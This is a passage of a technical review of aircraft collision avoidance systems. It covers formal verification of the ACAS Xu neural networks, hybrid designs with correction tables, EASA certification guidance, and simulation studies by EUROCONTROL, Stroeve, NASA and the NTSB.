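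Three limitations make the proof less useful. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, let alone most unmanned aircraft. The proof also applies only to the rounded networks, so an operator would have to install the rounding on the aircraft to benefit from it. Finally, the search checks for an NMAC only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. Bak and Tran say they could extend the method to cover the time between checks.

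They also tried the speeds used for HorizontalCAS, 200 and 185 feet per second. The rounded ACAS Xu networks were safe at those speeds too, and the proof took about a minute. So the networks are safe at some low speeds, and a proof for one pair of speeds gives little information about other pairs.

### Why random simulation gave such low numbers

Bak and Tran tested whether ordinary simulation would have found the same failures. They drew 1.5 million random encounters, with the intruder just outside the networks' range and every direction and speed in the allowed ranges equally likely, and repeated this a hundred times. When the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout, an average of 17.07 encounters per 1.5 million ended in an NMAC. When they started at different altitudes and lost vertical separation after 25 to 160 seconds, the average was 0.07, or about seven in all 150 million.

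In the level encounters that failed, the ownship averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. (One sentence in the paper swaps the slow and fast aircraft.) The fastest ownship in any of these failures flew at 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a level encounter that failed with the ownship at 882. Random simulation therefore finds the most common kind of failure but misses the rarer ones.

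An average of 17.07 in 1.5 million is a probability of 0.0000114. Julian and colleagues reported a P(NMAC) of 0.0001451 for their final array, about 13 times as high, but the two probabilities are not comparable because they refer to different encounters.

Most of the uniformly drawn encounters are harmless. Two aircraft 62,000 feet apart pass within 500 feet of each other only if their relative motion points within about half a degree of a direct hit, which happens in about 0.26 per cent of draws, or 3,850 in 1.5 million. The 2018 encounters were much more demanding, since the table alerted in two thirds of them. They also included sensor noise, which makes NMACs more likely. But uniform draws contain many pairs of speeds that are rare in real traffic, such as 80 knots and 590 knots at the same altitude, and the networks did worst in those encounters.

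In the uniform draws, an ownship that always flew straight would have had roughly 3,850 NMACs per 1.5 million level encounters. Checks once a second would miss some of them, but even if they missed half, the 17 NMACs counted with the networks would be less than 1 per cent of the remainder. Under ideal conditions, the networks therefore reduce the number of NMACs in these draws by more than 99 per cent.

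The word "unsafe" in the paper's title is accurate in that the networks cause collisions under conditions in which they should cause none, and these failures matter even if the average collision rate is low. But the word is easily misread as a claim about how often the networks fail. The search was designed to find failures, so the speed at which it found them doesn't measure how often they would occur. Estimating that would require simulating the same networks in encounters drawn from a model of real traffic.

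### Did the compression cause the failures?

Bak and Tran tested the public networks, not the ones in the 2018 simulations:

| | Public networks | Networks of the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 6 layers of 50 units | 6 layers of 45 units |
| Weights and constants per network | about 13,300 | about 11,000 |
| Best advisory | lowest score | highest score |

The difference in the last row could be only a change of sign, but the networks do differ in their number of units. *Reluplex* described the public networks in early 2017, before the 2018 study, so those networks may also lack the two repairs that brought P(NMAC) down to the table's level. Either way, the counterexamples don't directly contradict the 2018 results, and those results can't be used to estimate how often the public networks fail.

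Bak and Tran's simulated system also has no online costs and takes the advisory with the best score straight from the network. The online cost that keeps a strong turn from weakening too early would have mattered here. In the first of the four encounters, the advisory alternates between strong right and weak right several times, and in the tail chase it weakens for two seconds just before the NMAC. The complete system would have flown these encounters differently, but not necessarily safely.

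Bak and Tran did not test the table. A network trained to copy a table will also copy its mistakes, and the checks of ACAS Xa, which used a table rather than networks, found unsafe advisories. The tail chase could have come from either the table or the networks, but the sudden change of advisory when the intruder passes directly behind looks more like a fault of the networks, because their design does not treat −180 and +180 degrees as the same direction.

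The backward search could settle whether the table also turns the ownship into the intruder's path, and it should be easier to run on the table than on the networks. Nearest-neighbour lookup already rounds every state to a grid point, so the researchers would not have to add any rounding, and a proof or a collision would apply to the table exactly as it is. If the table made the same turn, the fault would lie in the optimisation, and a more accurate network would just reproduce it more closely.

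## Networks combined with correction tables, 2021 to 2026

A compressed version of ACAS Xu can match the original table exactly if the developers also store the network's mistakes. Before installation, they run the network on every state in the original table and record each state where it picks the wrong advisory, along with the right one, in a *correction table*. On the aircraft, the system checks the correction table first and runs the network only if the current state isn't there. The network can therefore be small, since it doesn't have to get every state right.

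Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed this hybrid design in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). In 2026, Christensen and colleagues built the first public version, which they call a Safety Net, for the simplified systems HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS.

### One state through the check

The HorizontalCAS hybrid has 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has its own correction table. In a hypothetical encounter, the last advisory was clear of conflict (COC), τ is 12 seconds, and the intruder is 7,800 feet away, 31 degrees to the left, on a heading 100 degrees from the ownship's.

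1. The system rounds each value to the nearest grid point, which gives 10 seconds, 7,000 feet, 27 degrees and 99 degrees.
2. It selects the network and the correction table for COC and 10 seconds.
3. It looks for the rounded distance and angles in that correction table. If they are there, it issues the stored advisory, say weak right, and doesn't run the network.
4. If they aren't there, it runs the network on the rounded values and issues the advisory with the highest output.

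Either way, the ownship gets the original table's advisory for that grid point.

### Boxes of states in 2021

Damour and colleagues also wanted a guarantee for states between the grid points. They divided the state space into boxes with grid points at the corners, which gave 36.8 billion boxes when all five continuous variables could vary. To make the check manageable, they set τ to zero and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder. That left 304,000 boxes covering distance, bearing and heading.

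A network passes a box if every advisory it can give inside the box is also the table's advisory for at least one corner. A fast program that overestimates the range of the network's outputs cleared the easy boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and a similar program then took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network, to check the rest. The boxes that failed went into the correction table.

Before correction, the two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of states. At ranges beyond 10,000 feet, about 95 per cent of the table's advisories are COC, so a network that always output COC would agree with the table about as often there. Below 5,000 feet, only 15 per cent are COC, and the networks were also less accurate at short range.

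The public networks that Reluplex examined needed a correction table of 974 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, it covered about 40,600 boxes, or 13 per cent of the total. The new networks needed much smaller tables, although the published figures conflict. In their text, Damour and colleagues give about 4 kilobytes for each of two designs, while Christensen and colleagues quote 162 and 39 kilobytes from the same study. Even a 162-kilobyte table would cover only about 2 per cent of the boxes.

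The fixed speeds are a bigger limitation. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, because the advisories are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. But most of the failures that Bak and Tran found by random simulation involved intruders flying at around 1,000 feet per second, a speed this check does not cover.

### Every grid point in 2026

Christensen and colleagues checked grid points instead of boxes, but for every value of τ and every previous advisory. They trained their networks only to name the best advisory, not to estimate all the scores. This cut the typical number of errors to a tenth or less, especially in small networks. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they had tried only one network shape, which they had designed for estimating scores.

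The 2026 study also compared networks of different sizes, training each design five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Wider networks were no better on average, and their results varied more between training runs. The final hybrids use the best of the five runs for each network. In the table below, the numbers of states and corrections and the last row are calculated from the study's grid sizes and error rates.

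| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States in the original table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| States in the correction tables | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of every best advisory, one byte each | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

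After correction, both systems match their tables at every grid point. Computing an advisory on a desktop processor takes 20 microseconds for HorizontalCAS and 46 for VerticalCAS.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that they say a table-based ACAS X needs, but that table contains scores and covers far more states. Because the hybrids store only the best advisory, they should also be compared with a plain list of best advisories. Such a list would be less than half the size of the HorizontalCAS hybrid and less than a sixth the size of the VerticalCAS one, so the networks save no space at this scale.

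Much of the VerticalCAS total comes from a wasteful format that uses about 280 bytes per correction. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a format using 17 bytes per correction would reduce the total to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list. But the decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues already store larger tables in less than 3 megabytes each, without a network.

Christensen and colleagues also caution that a hybrid for the real ACAS Xu would be much larger. HorizontalCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, while the real system must handle speeds up to 600 knots. With a similar grid over the full ranges, each network would have to cover about 1.2 billion states instead of 53,792. If it still got 0.35 per cent of them wrong, it would need 4.2 million corrections. At 13 bytes each, the compact size for HorizontalCAS, the correction tables for 40 networks would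 total about 2.2 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 2.4-gigabyte table that the first networks were meant to replace. The error rate on such a table could be quite different.

### What full agreement covers

The 2026 guarantee applies only to grid points. When the aircraft are about 7,000 feet apart, the HorizontalCAS grid points are spaced 2,000 feet apart in distance and 9 degrees apart in bearing, or about 1,100 feet sideways. Because the hybrid rounds states between grid points to the nearest one, its advisories have the same abrupt jumps as those from nearest-neighbour lookup.

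The 2021 guarantee covers the space between grid points, but it is looser than exact agreement. In 13 per cent of the boxes, the table's advisory differs between corners. If some corners have strong left and others strong right, the network passes even if it gives strong right next to a strong-left corner. Damour and colleagues write that the network's outputs will be exactly the same as the table's, but their test establishes this only for the other 87 per cent of boxes.

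ACAS Xu uses both the scores and the best advisory, but neither guarantee covers the scores. The 2026 networks don't estimate scores. The networks selected in 2021 do, but the check compares only the best advisory. Online costs could therefore still make them behave differently from the table, as happened in the 2018 simulations.

The correction table does remove errors that come from the network alone. Christensen and colleagues suspect that many HorizontalCAS errors arise because the angles jump from −180 to +180 degrees, as the bearing did just before one of Bak and Tran's collisions. The hybrid corrects these errors at the grid points. (Giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle would remove the jump itself, and they suggest trying this.)

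Any errors in the table remain in the hybrid. The earlier proof that HorizontalCAS networks keep the aircraft apart doesn't apply to the hybrid, because it covered different networks. It also failed when both aircraft had the same speed, as they do in the 2026 version.

### No published encounter simulations

Neither study reports P(NMAC), alert rates or reversals for its hybrid. Damour and colleagues say they developed tests to compare the network-based design with the real table in a simulator, but they give no results and leave the simulation evidence to later work. In the presentation *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, co-author Pagetti (2022) lists an ACAS Xu simulator among the group's results but also gives no encounter statistics. Christensen and colleagues report only the comparison at grid points and the running times.

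With one intruder, exact measurements and no online costs, the 2026 hybrid gives the same advisory every second as a table with nearest-neighbour lookup. Aircraft using either system would therefore fly every encounter identically, so P(NMAC) would be the same. Rounding to the nearest table entry also removes the smooth interpolation that Julian and colleagues credited for the networks' good results in 2016, so any safety advantage from interpolation would be lost.

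A more useful simulation would compare the hybrid with a table that interpolates between grid points, as Christensen and colleagues say the original does. It would need sensor noise and encounters drawn from a model of real traffic, because rounding matters most when small position errors push the state back and forth across a boundary. For the 2021 design, it should examine encounters that pass through boxes whose corners have different advisories. Running the hybrid and the interpolating table on the same encounters would show whether their differences lead to any induced collisions.

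### Why regulators want more than a good average

Developers of aircraft software normally break each requirement down into smaller ones, write code for each, and check the code against it. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) that this approach needs significant changes for trained models. In a network, a behaviour such as turning away from an intruder on the left is spread over thousands of weights, so no line of code corresponds to it.

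EASA therefore proposes *learning assurance*, which would require developers to show, through planned and systematic work, that they have found and corrected the errors in the training process. They would also have to show that the network performs well enough on unseen inputs and remains reliable in all foreseeable conditions.

One objective requires a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on its training data. For large networks, statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful. The hybrid avoids this problem because the developers have checked every grid point and corrected every error, so no new grid points remain. Under another objective, developers must verify the network against its requirements. If the table is the requirement, the same check does this.

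In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) develop this reasoning into an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. They based it on a standard that a joint EUROCAE and SAE working group was still drafting, and they warn that parts of the case might have to change.

The weak point is treating the table as the requirement. The actual requirement is to keep aircraft apart without too many alerts, and the evidence that a table meets it is limited to the table's own simulations and proofs. In their assurance case, Damour and colleagues include the objection that relying on the standardised table may not be enough. Their response is to simulate both designs, which makes the missing results more important.

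In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which a person may supervise from a distance or not be involved. This could matter for unmanned aircraft that follow advisories automatically. According to Christensen and colleagues, the draft also splits the objective on new inputs in two, with one limit to estimate in advance and one to verify afterwards. The hybrid satisfies the second part, but the first still has the problem of loose statistical limits.

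A correction table may still not be enough for approval. Under Issue 02, EASA will at first accept no machine-learning components with items at the two strictest assurance levels, A and B. Christensen and colleagues say that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, so a collision avoidance network would probably fall under this restriction. EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside such a component, which makes it harder to argue that the correction table allows a less strict standard for the network. EASA expects to revisit the restriction as it gains experience. Its paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) lists this guidance alongside a formal proposal for detailed rules, published in November 2025.

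### The official ACAS Xu uses tables

The standard for ACAS Xu appeared in December 2020, as DO-386 from the US standards body RTCA and ED-275 from its European counterpart EUROCAE. The RTCA (2020) edition is 1,935 pages long, according to a catalogue entry. The second volume, EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), describes the algorithms that track other aircraft and choose the advisories.

These algorithms use lookup tables. Clavière and colleagues describe the standard's controller as taking its advisories from a set of tables, and the 45 networks as an alternative design. Perotto's *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (2024) lists the huge score table among the drawbacks of the current specification. RTCA's *Special Committee 147* (2020), the minutes of the meeting that reviewed the final draft, records a fix to how the software looks up values in a table for coordinating turns.

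The standard also describes a more complex system than the one the networks copied. Its turn advisories give the ownship a direction to turn towards, instead of a choice between weak and strong turns, and it combines them with advice to climb or descend. A network or hybrid trained on the early table could not directly replace the system in the standard, even if it matched that table perfectly.

Manufacturers may have some freedom to depart from the published design. The minutes mention an appendix with guidance on expected modifications. RTCA's standard for ACAS Xa allows some alternative implementations if they perform equivalently and still work with other aircraft's systems. A network might qualify under such a rule, but the manufacturer would have to demonstrate equivalent performance.

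No approved collision avoidance system appears to use a neural network. In an undated presentation from March 2022 or later, the FAA reported that it had not yet certified any equipment under its approval standard for ACAS Xa, which uses tables. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, an undated Aviation Week article, expected the first European approvals of AI systems to be for runway overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection, which is a separate task from deciding how to avoid an aircraft.

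## Pilots, sensors and new aircraft in the simulations, 2019 to 2026

The official versions of ACAS X use tables, so most of the large simulations since 2019 have tested tables rather than networks. The results of these simulations depend heavily on assumptions about pilots, sensors and traffic, which would matter just as much in a test of a network.

### The European validation of ACAS Xa

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), written for EASA, compares ACAS Xa with TCAS version 7.1 in European traffic. Its encounters come from CREME, which adapts Lincoln Laboratory's correlated encounter model to Europe. The data, mostly from 2015 and 2016, cover more than 12 million flight hours over nine countries. CREME distinguishes aircraft by performance, whereas the US model distinguishes classes of airspace.

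EUROCONTROL built two versions of the model. In the version for measuring risk, the aircraft always pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally. ACAS Xa's advisories hardly change that distance, so encounters with wider passes can't become an NMAC and are left out. Of about 1.6 million recorded encounters, only 22,876 were close enough to use in this version. In the version for counting alerts, which uses 191,114 recorded encounters, the aircraft can pass up to 5 nautical miles apart.

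The safety test used 9 million sampled encounters. EUROCONTROL varied the equipment, sensor errors and pilot behaviour, giving about 140 million combinations, which took three months to run on rented computers. Where possible, it compared the two systems on the same encounters and counted only those with different outcomes, as in the paired test described earlier.

When pilots followed every advisory, TCAS had a risk ratio of about 4.9 per cent. The ratio for ACAS Xa was about 4.2 per cent, or 3.7 per cent if the intruder had ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position about once a second. EUROCONTROL puts these reductions relative to TCAS at 16 and 24 per cent. If both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, the risk ratio was below 0.2 per cent with either system, so nearly all the remaining NMACs involved intruders without one.

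ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS in one altitude band, between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. When both aircraft were equipped, it had significantly more NMACs there, and the increase was in induced ones. In several of them, one aircraft was chasing another vertically, and a level-off advisory from ACAS Xa took an aircraft through the other's altitude. The NMAC counts were so small that EUROCONTROL needed 6.6 million of its 9 million encounters for this case alone. It recommended accepting ACAS Xa anyway, because the overall benefit was about ten times as large as this loss. When one of two pilots ignored the advisories, the remaining risk was also up to 47 per cent lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS.

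### Fewer alerts, with a few gaps

Early US comparisons of alerts relied mostly on encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory, but EUROCONTROL used recorded encounters in which either system alerted when simulated. TCAS alerted in 1,376 of them and ACAS Xa in 572, or 58 per cent fewer. In encounters sampled from CREME, the reduction was 43 per cent. The largest improvement came when one aircraft levelled off 1,000 feet from another, a common cause of unnecessary alerts. In recorded encounters of this kind, ACAS Xa issued 86 per cent fewer advisories than TCAS.

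ACAS Xa's lower alert rate also meant fewer corrective advisories in very close encounters. The recordings contained 86 such encounters. TCAS failed to issue a corrective advisory in 2 of them and ACAS Xa in 13, while the European criteria allowed at most 4. EUROCONTROL accepted the result because the aircraft in these cases were converging very slowly and the safety simulations showed no harmful effect on collision risk.

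Recorded encounters and encounters sampled from the model sometimes gave opposite results about which system was better. ACAS Xa caused 39 per cent more deviations of over 300 feet from the planned altitude in the recorded encounters, but 24 per cent fewer in the sampled ones. EUROCONTROL trusts the recordings more, since building a model can distort the encounters. The risk ratios cannot be checked against the recordings, because dangerous encounters are too rare in them.

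### Twenty runs of the same encounter

Validation studies of this kind usually simulate each encounter once, with a standard pilot, and calculate the effects of altimeter errors and unresponsive pilots afterwards. In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, Stroeve (2023) tests whether these shortcuts give accurate results. Stroeve works at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which helped to build CAVEAT, the simulator that EUROCONTROL used.

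Stroeve uses *agent-based simulation*, which models each pilot, sensor, avoidance system and aircraft as a separate part that affects the others during the encounter. In his encounters, two aircraft carrying the same avoidance system pass at 12,000 feet. The encounters differ in whether the aircraft turn and whether they change their vertical rate. He draws speeds and manoeuvres evenly from fixed ranges, so his results show which manoeuvres cause trouble but not how risky any real airspace is.

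For each encounter type, he simulated 50,000 encounters 20 times each, with new random errors every time. In each run, both altimeters had a constant error with a standard deviation of about 54 feet, plus a small fluctuation. The measured distance had a constant error with a standard deviation of 125 feet and a fluctuating error with a standard deviation of 50 feet. The bearing errors had a standard deviation of 12 to 18 degrees.

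The table covers encounters that would all end in an NMAC without a system. Each figure is the percentage that still did.

| Aircraft paths | Both pilots respond: TCAS | Both pilots respond: ACAS Xa | One never responds: TCAS | One never responds: ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| With turns | 0.21 | 0.005 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| With changes of vertical rate | 0.18 | 0.16 | 2.13 | 1.53 |
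| With both | 0.39 | 0.34 | 3.33 | 3.98 |

ACAS Xa's clearest advantage was in encounters with turns and steady vertical rates. In one such encounter, TCAS issued its first advisories 5 seconds before the aircraft passed, too late to prevent an NMAC. ACAS Xa issued a level-off advisory to the climbing aircraft 27 seconds before the pass, and the two aircraft passed 456 feet apart vertically.

The differences in the lower rows are less certain than Stroeve's margins of error suggest. He calculates those margins as if all million runs were independent, but each encounter was run 20 times. In the row for changes of vertical rate, TCAS had about 1,800 NMACs and ACAS Xa about 1,600. In the worst case, all 20 runs of an encounter ended the same way. The NMACs then came from only about 90 and 80 encounters, and chance could explain the gap.

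### When a small altitude error changes the whole flight

The usual way to handle altimeter errors is to simulate the encounter without them, take the vertical distance d at which the aircraft pass, and calculate the probability that the true distance was below 100 feet:

P = F((100 − d) ÷ σ) − F((−100 − d) ÷ σ)

Here F is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of the two altimeters' combined error. With a standard deviation of 54 feet for each altimeter, σ is √(54² + 54²), or about 76 feet. If the aircraft pass 200 feet apart vertically in the simulation, the encounter counts as 0.09 of an NMAC. If they pass at the same altitude, it counts as 0.81.

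This assumes that the error only shifts the final distance by a few dozen feet. But the system uses the wrong altitude throughout the encounter and may issue a different advisory because of it. Stroeve shows two runs of an encounter in which only one pilot responds to TCAS. Only the sensor errors differ between the runs. In the first run, TCAS tells the pilot to level off and then climb, and the aircraft pass 1,380 feet apart. In the second, it tells the same pilot to descend faster, and they pass 53 feet apart.

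Over all 20 runs, this encounter ended in 13 NMACs with TCAS and 5 with ACAS Xa. A tester who ran only one simulation, in which the aircraft ended 1,380 feet apart, would have counted the encounter as practically safe, even after carefully adding altimeter errors.

Stroeve compared the two methods using the same altimeter errors. When the aircraft manoeuvred, the usual method gave a lower P(NMAC) than repeated simulation, and the gap was larger for ACAS Xa:

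| Aircraft paths | Underestimate for TCAS | Underestimate for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| With turns | 5.3% | 38.8% |
| With changes of vertical rate | 7.4% | 17.0% |
| With both | 5.4% | 9.4% |

The 38.8 per cent applies to a very small risk, about 66 NMACs in a million runs, so the consistent direction of the results is more important than its size. Stroeve suggests that the developers may have tuned ACAS Xa on estimates made in the usual way, or without enough sensor error, so that it fits those conditions too closely. TCAS has cruder rules that nobody optimised in such detail. He didn't test this explanation, which would require tuning ACAS Xa again under different errors.

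EUROCONTROL also applied its altimeter errors after the simulation. If its results had the same bias as the middle row of the table, ACAS Xa's 16 per cent advantage would shrink to about 6 per cent. The true correction could be quite different, because most of the risk in the European study came from intruders without a system, which Stroeve did not simulate.

### Pilots who do not respond

Pilots ignore advisories often enough to dominate the simulation results. Stroeve cites an analysis of 1,176 advisories in Europe, in which pilots ignored the first advisory or moved the wrong way in 10 per cent of cases. In a larger set of recordings from around 20 US airports, pilots followed only 62 per cent of first advisories to climb or descend. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, the most common reason for not following an advisory was having seen the other aircraft.

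The usual calculation combines two sets of simulations, one in which both pilots respond and one in which a single pilot doesn't. If R is the probability of a response, then

P(NMAC) = R × P(both respond) + (1 − R) × P(one does not)

For TCAS on straight paths with R = 0.9, the usual formula and the values in the table above give 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.00478, or about 0.0005. Stroeve instead let each simulated pilot decide independently, with a 10 per cent chance of ignoring every advisory in the encounter, and got 0.0111, about 23 times as much. Nearly all of the difference comes from encounters in which both pilots ignore the system, which the formula leaves out. These make up 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of all encounters, and no system can help in them. ACAS Xa did only slightly better than TCAS, at 0.0103.

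Stroeve also ran simulations in which 10 per cent of pilots ignored the first advisory, but 90 per cent of those followed a later one. P(NMAC) on straight paths fell to 0.0012 with TCAS and 0.0014 with ACAS Xa, about an eighth of the previous figures. So P(NMAC) depends far more on whether pilots keep ignoring advisories than on which of the two systems they have. European data suggest that pilots follow later advisories more often than first ones, but there is less evidence on this than on first responses.

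Some Airbus aircraft can follow TCAS advisories automatically, which removes most of this risk. An unmanned aircraft that followed ACAS Xu without waiting for its remote pilot would also avoid most of it. A larger share of the remaining risk would then depend on the quality of the table or network.

### More prevented, more induced

In Stroeve's other encounters, the aircraft would have passed safely without a collision avoidance system, 110 to 500 feet apart vertically and up to 2,500 feet horizontally. When vertical rates changed, ACAS Xa induced about 44 per cent more NMACs than TCAS, both with and without turns.

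With turns and changes of vertical rate, ACAS Xa resolved 500 more NMACs than TCAS per million dangerous encounters, but induced 147 more per million safe ones. TCAS would therefore have fewer NMACs in total if safe encounters were more than 3.4 times as common as dangerous ones. They may well be, because they cover a range of miss distances about 22 times as large.

This agrees with EUROCONTROL's finding of extra induced NMACs between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, since Stroeve's aircraft meet at 12,000 feet and both carry a system. But the two studies used the same simulator, so they are not fully independent. Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is better.

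### Safe separation without progress

ACAS Xu first gives a remote pilot guidance on keeping well clear of other traffic, and issues collision avoidance advisories only if that fails. Stroeve reports in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that when the pilots of two unmanned aircraft strictly follow the well-clear guidance, the aircraft can end up in a *livelock*, in which they keep responding to each other but can't get past. Because the aircraft stay apart, a test that only counts NMACs would not reveal this.

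The encounters used to develop ACAS Xu also came from models of manned traffic, because there were too few radar recordings of unmanned aircraft. Outsiders can test the resulting tables, which take up about 5 gigabytes, but can't recompute them under different assumptions because the published standard leaves out the model and costs used to produce them. Stroeve argues that regulators need validation methods that are sufficiently independent of the simulations used for tuning.

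### Encounters for aircraft that hardly fly yet

The lack of data is worse for ACAS Xr, which is meant for air taxis as well as helicopters. To make up for this, NASA and the company CAL Analytics paired planned routes for air taxis and unmanned cargo aircraft with 21 days of recorded traffic over Southern California (Adami, Calhoun and colleagues, 2021, *Encounter Generation, Simulation, and Analysis*).

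The researchers started all the flights at the same moment, because the aircraft would rarely have met at their actual times of day. They kept every pair that came within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 2,000 feet vertically, which produced about 10 million two-minute encounters. Without a collision avoidance system, 3,563 of the 3,475,077 encounters that involved air taxis ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), or about one in 1,000.

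The method produces many encounters but doesn't show how often they would happen, so it can't give a risk per flight hour. It also assumes that the recorded aircraft would have flown the same way with air taxis around them, but controllers would probably have redirected some of those aircraft.

Early results for ACAS Xr varied widely from day to day. Adami and colleagues report what appear to be NMAC counts for four of the days. ACAS Xr reduced the count from 274 to 4, from 196 to 1 and from 160 to 1 on three of them, but only from 163 to 52 on the other, and they don't explain the exception. Together the four days give a risk ratio of 0.07, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the day with 52 NMACs. Adami and colleagues describe their analysis as unfinished, and it used a pilot model with fixed delays.

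### Slowing down instead of turning

Air taxis may have to stay inside narrow corridors, where climbing or turning to avoid another aircraft would be undesirable. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested whether an air taxi could avoid collisions by speeding up or slowing down along its route. They computed a table for these speed changes in the same way as for other versions of ACAS X.

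For passengers' comfort and because of the aircraft's limits, the advisories changed the aircraft's speed by only a sixteenth of a g, or about 2 feet per second every second. At that rate, an aircraft is only 100 feet from where it would otherwise have been after 10 seconds, and 900 feet after 30 seconds. The system therefore has to alert early, when it is less clear whether there is danger.

On encounters from Lincoln Laboratory's correlated model, speed advisories alone had a risk ratio 6 to 69 times as high as vertical or horizontal advisories, depending on the comparison. Their risk ratio exceeded ICAO's limits whether or not the intruder had a collision avoidance system. In a head-on encounter at the same altitude, slowing down delays the collision but doesn't prevent it. On a separate set of encounters, speed advisories also produced three to four times as many alerts as the other two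 types.

For hovering aircraft, the risk ratio was 0.209 with speed advisories, 0.172 with turns and 0.028 with climbs and descents. Hovering had seemed a better case for speed advisories because the aircraft can start moving from rest. Most of the failures with speed advisories were in head-on and overtaking encounters, while turns worked about equally well whichever direction the other aircraft came from.

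If the pilot followed every advisory, adding speed advisories to the other two kinds lowered P(NMAC) slightly, from 0.0000168 to 0.0000141. But a pilot who receives three instructions at once may follow only one. Katz and colleagues assumed that the pilot was equally likely to follow each kind of advisory and had a 10 per cent chance of following none, whether there were two kinds or three. The chance of following a given kind is therefore 1 − √0.1 = 68 per cent with two kinds and 1 − ∛0.1 = 54 per cent with three.

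Under this assumption, adding speed advisories raises P(NMAC) by 44 per cent, from 0.000331 to 0.000477. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 12 per cent of cases in which the pilot only changes speed. Katz and colleagues assumed this pilot behaviour rather than measuring it, but the result shows that an extra advisory can help an automatic system and still make a piloted aircraft less safe. They conclude that speed advisories are less safe and less efficient than the existing kinds.

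### Replaying the Washington collision

Lincoln Laboratory simulated the January 2025 collision over Washington for the US National Transportation Safety Board, whose report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes the method. The laboratory started from the two recorded flight paths, using either radar positions 4.7 seconds apart or the investigators' best estimate for every second. It then varied the surveillance errors and ran each combination of equipment at least 100 times. The simulated pilots ignored traffic warnings but followed every advisory, responding 5 seconds after the first and 3 seconds after any later one.

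The reductions below are relative to the jet's TCAS with its present limit of 900 feet.

| System on the jet | System on the helicopter | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS, advisories down to 300 feet | None | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, advisories down to 300 feet | None | More than 90% |
| TCAS, present limit | ACAS Xr, still in development | More than 50% |

Much of the improvement came from the lower limit, since TCAS benefited from it too. ACAS Xa has the same limit as TCAS today, so installing it on the jet without lowering that limit would not have produced an advisory. Wagner reports that its traffic warning would have come 8 seconds earlier than TCAS's. That might have helped a real crew look for the helicopter, but it could not lower the simulated risk because the simulated pilots never manoeuvred on a warning alone. A cockpit display using ADS-B would have given its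 first alert 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than TCAS did.

The draft version of ACAS Xr stops issuing alerts below 200 feet, so in some runs the helicopter got none. Lincoln Laboratory expected a much larger benefit if that limit were 100 feet.

A hundred runs are enough to show effects of this size, but not to measure them precisely. If 10 of 100 runs ended in an NMAC, the true share could plausibly be from 5 to 18 per cent.

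### One accident and a whole airspace

The Washington simulations vary the errors around a single encounter, so they estimate the chance of an NMAC given that a jet and a helicopter are already on these two paths. A risk ratio for an airspace averages over millions of different encounters, most of which need no intervention. The 90 per cent reduction therefore doesn't mean that lowering the limit would prevent 90 per cent of NMACs near airports, or even reduce their number.

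Suppose that jets make a million approaches near low-flying helicopters, and 10 end in an NMAC. A lower limit prevents 9 of these but causes an unnecessary climb on 1 per cent of the other approaches. About 10,000 crews then break off a landing, and if one in 1,000 of those climbs leads to an NMAC with another aircraft, there are 10 new NMACs. The total rises from 10 to 11, although a simulation of any of the original 10 encounters would probably have made the lower limit look like a clear improvement.

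These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be strongly positive. To estimate it, testers would need encounters drawn from low-altitude traffic around airports, including the many safe ones. Lincoln Laboratory's correlated model of 2008 and CREME can't supply them, because neither covers altitudes below 1,000 feet.

According to NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, RTCA set up a team after the accident to study changes to the alerting standards, and NASA asked pilots what they thought of lower limits for ACAS Xa. In one of NASA's scenarios, a jet on approach meets an aircraft flying at 500 feet. The crew gets only a traffic warning, at 990 feet, under the present limit, but a proposed limit of 500 feet adds an advisory to climb at 750 feet. The NTSB's published results are for a limit of 300 feet, so they don't show how much a 500-foot limit would have helped over Washington.

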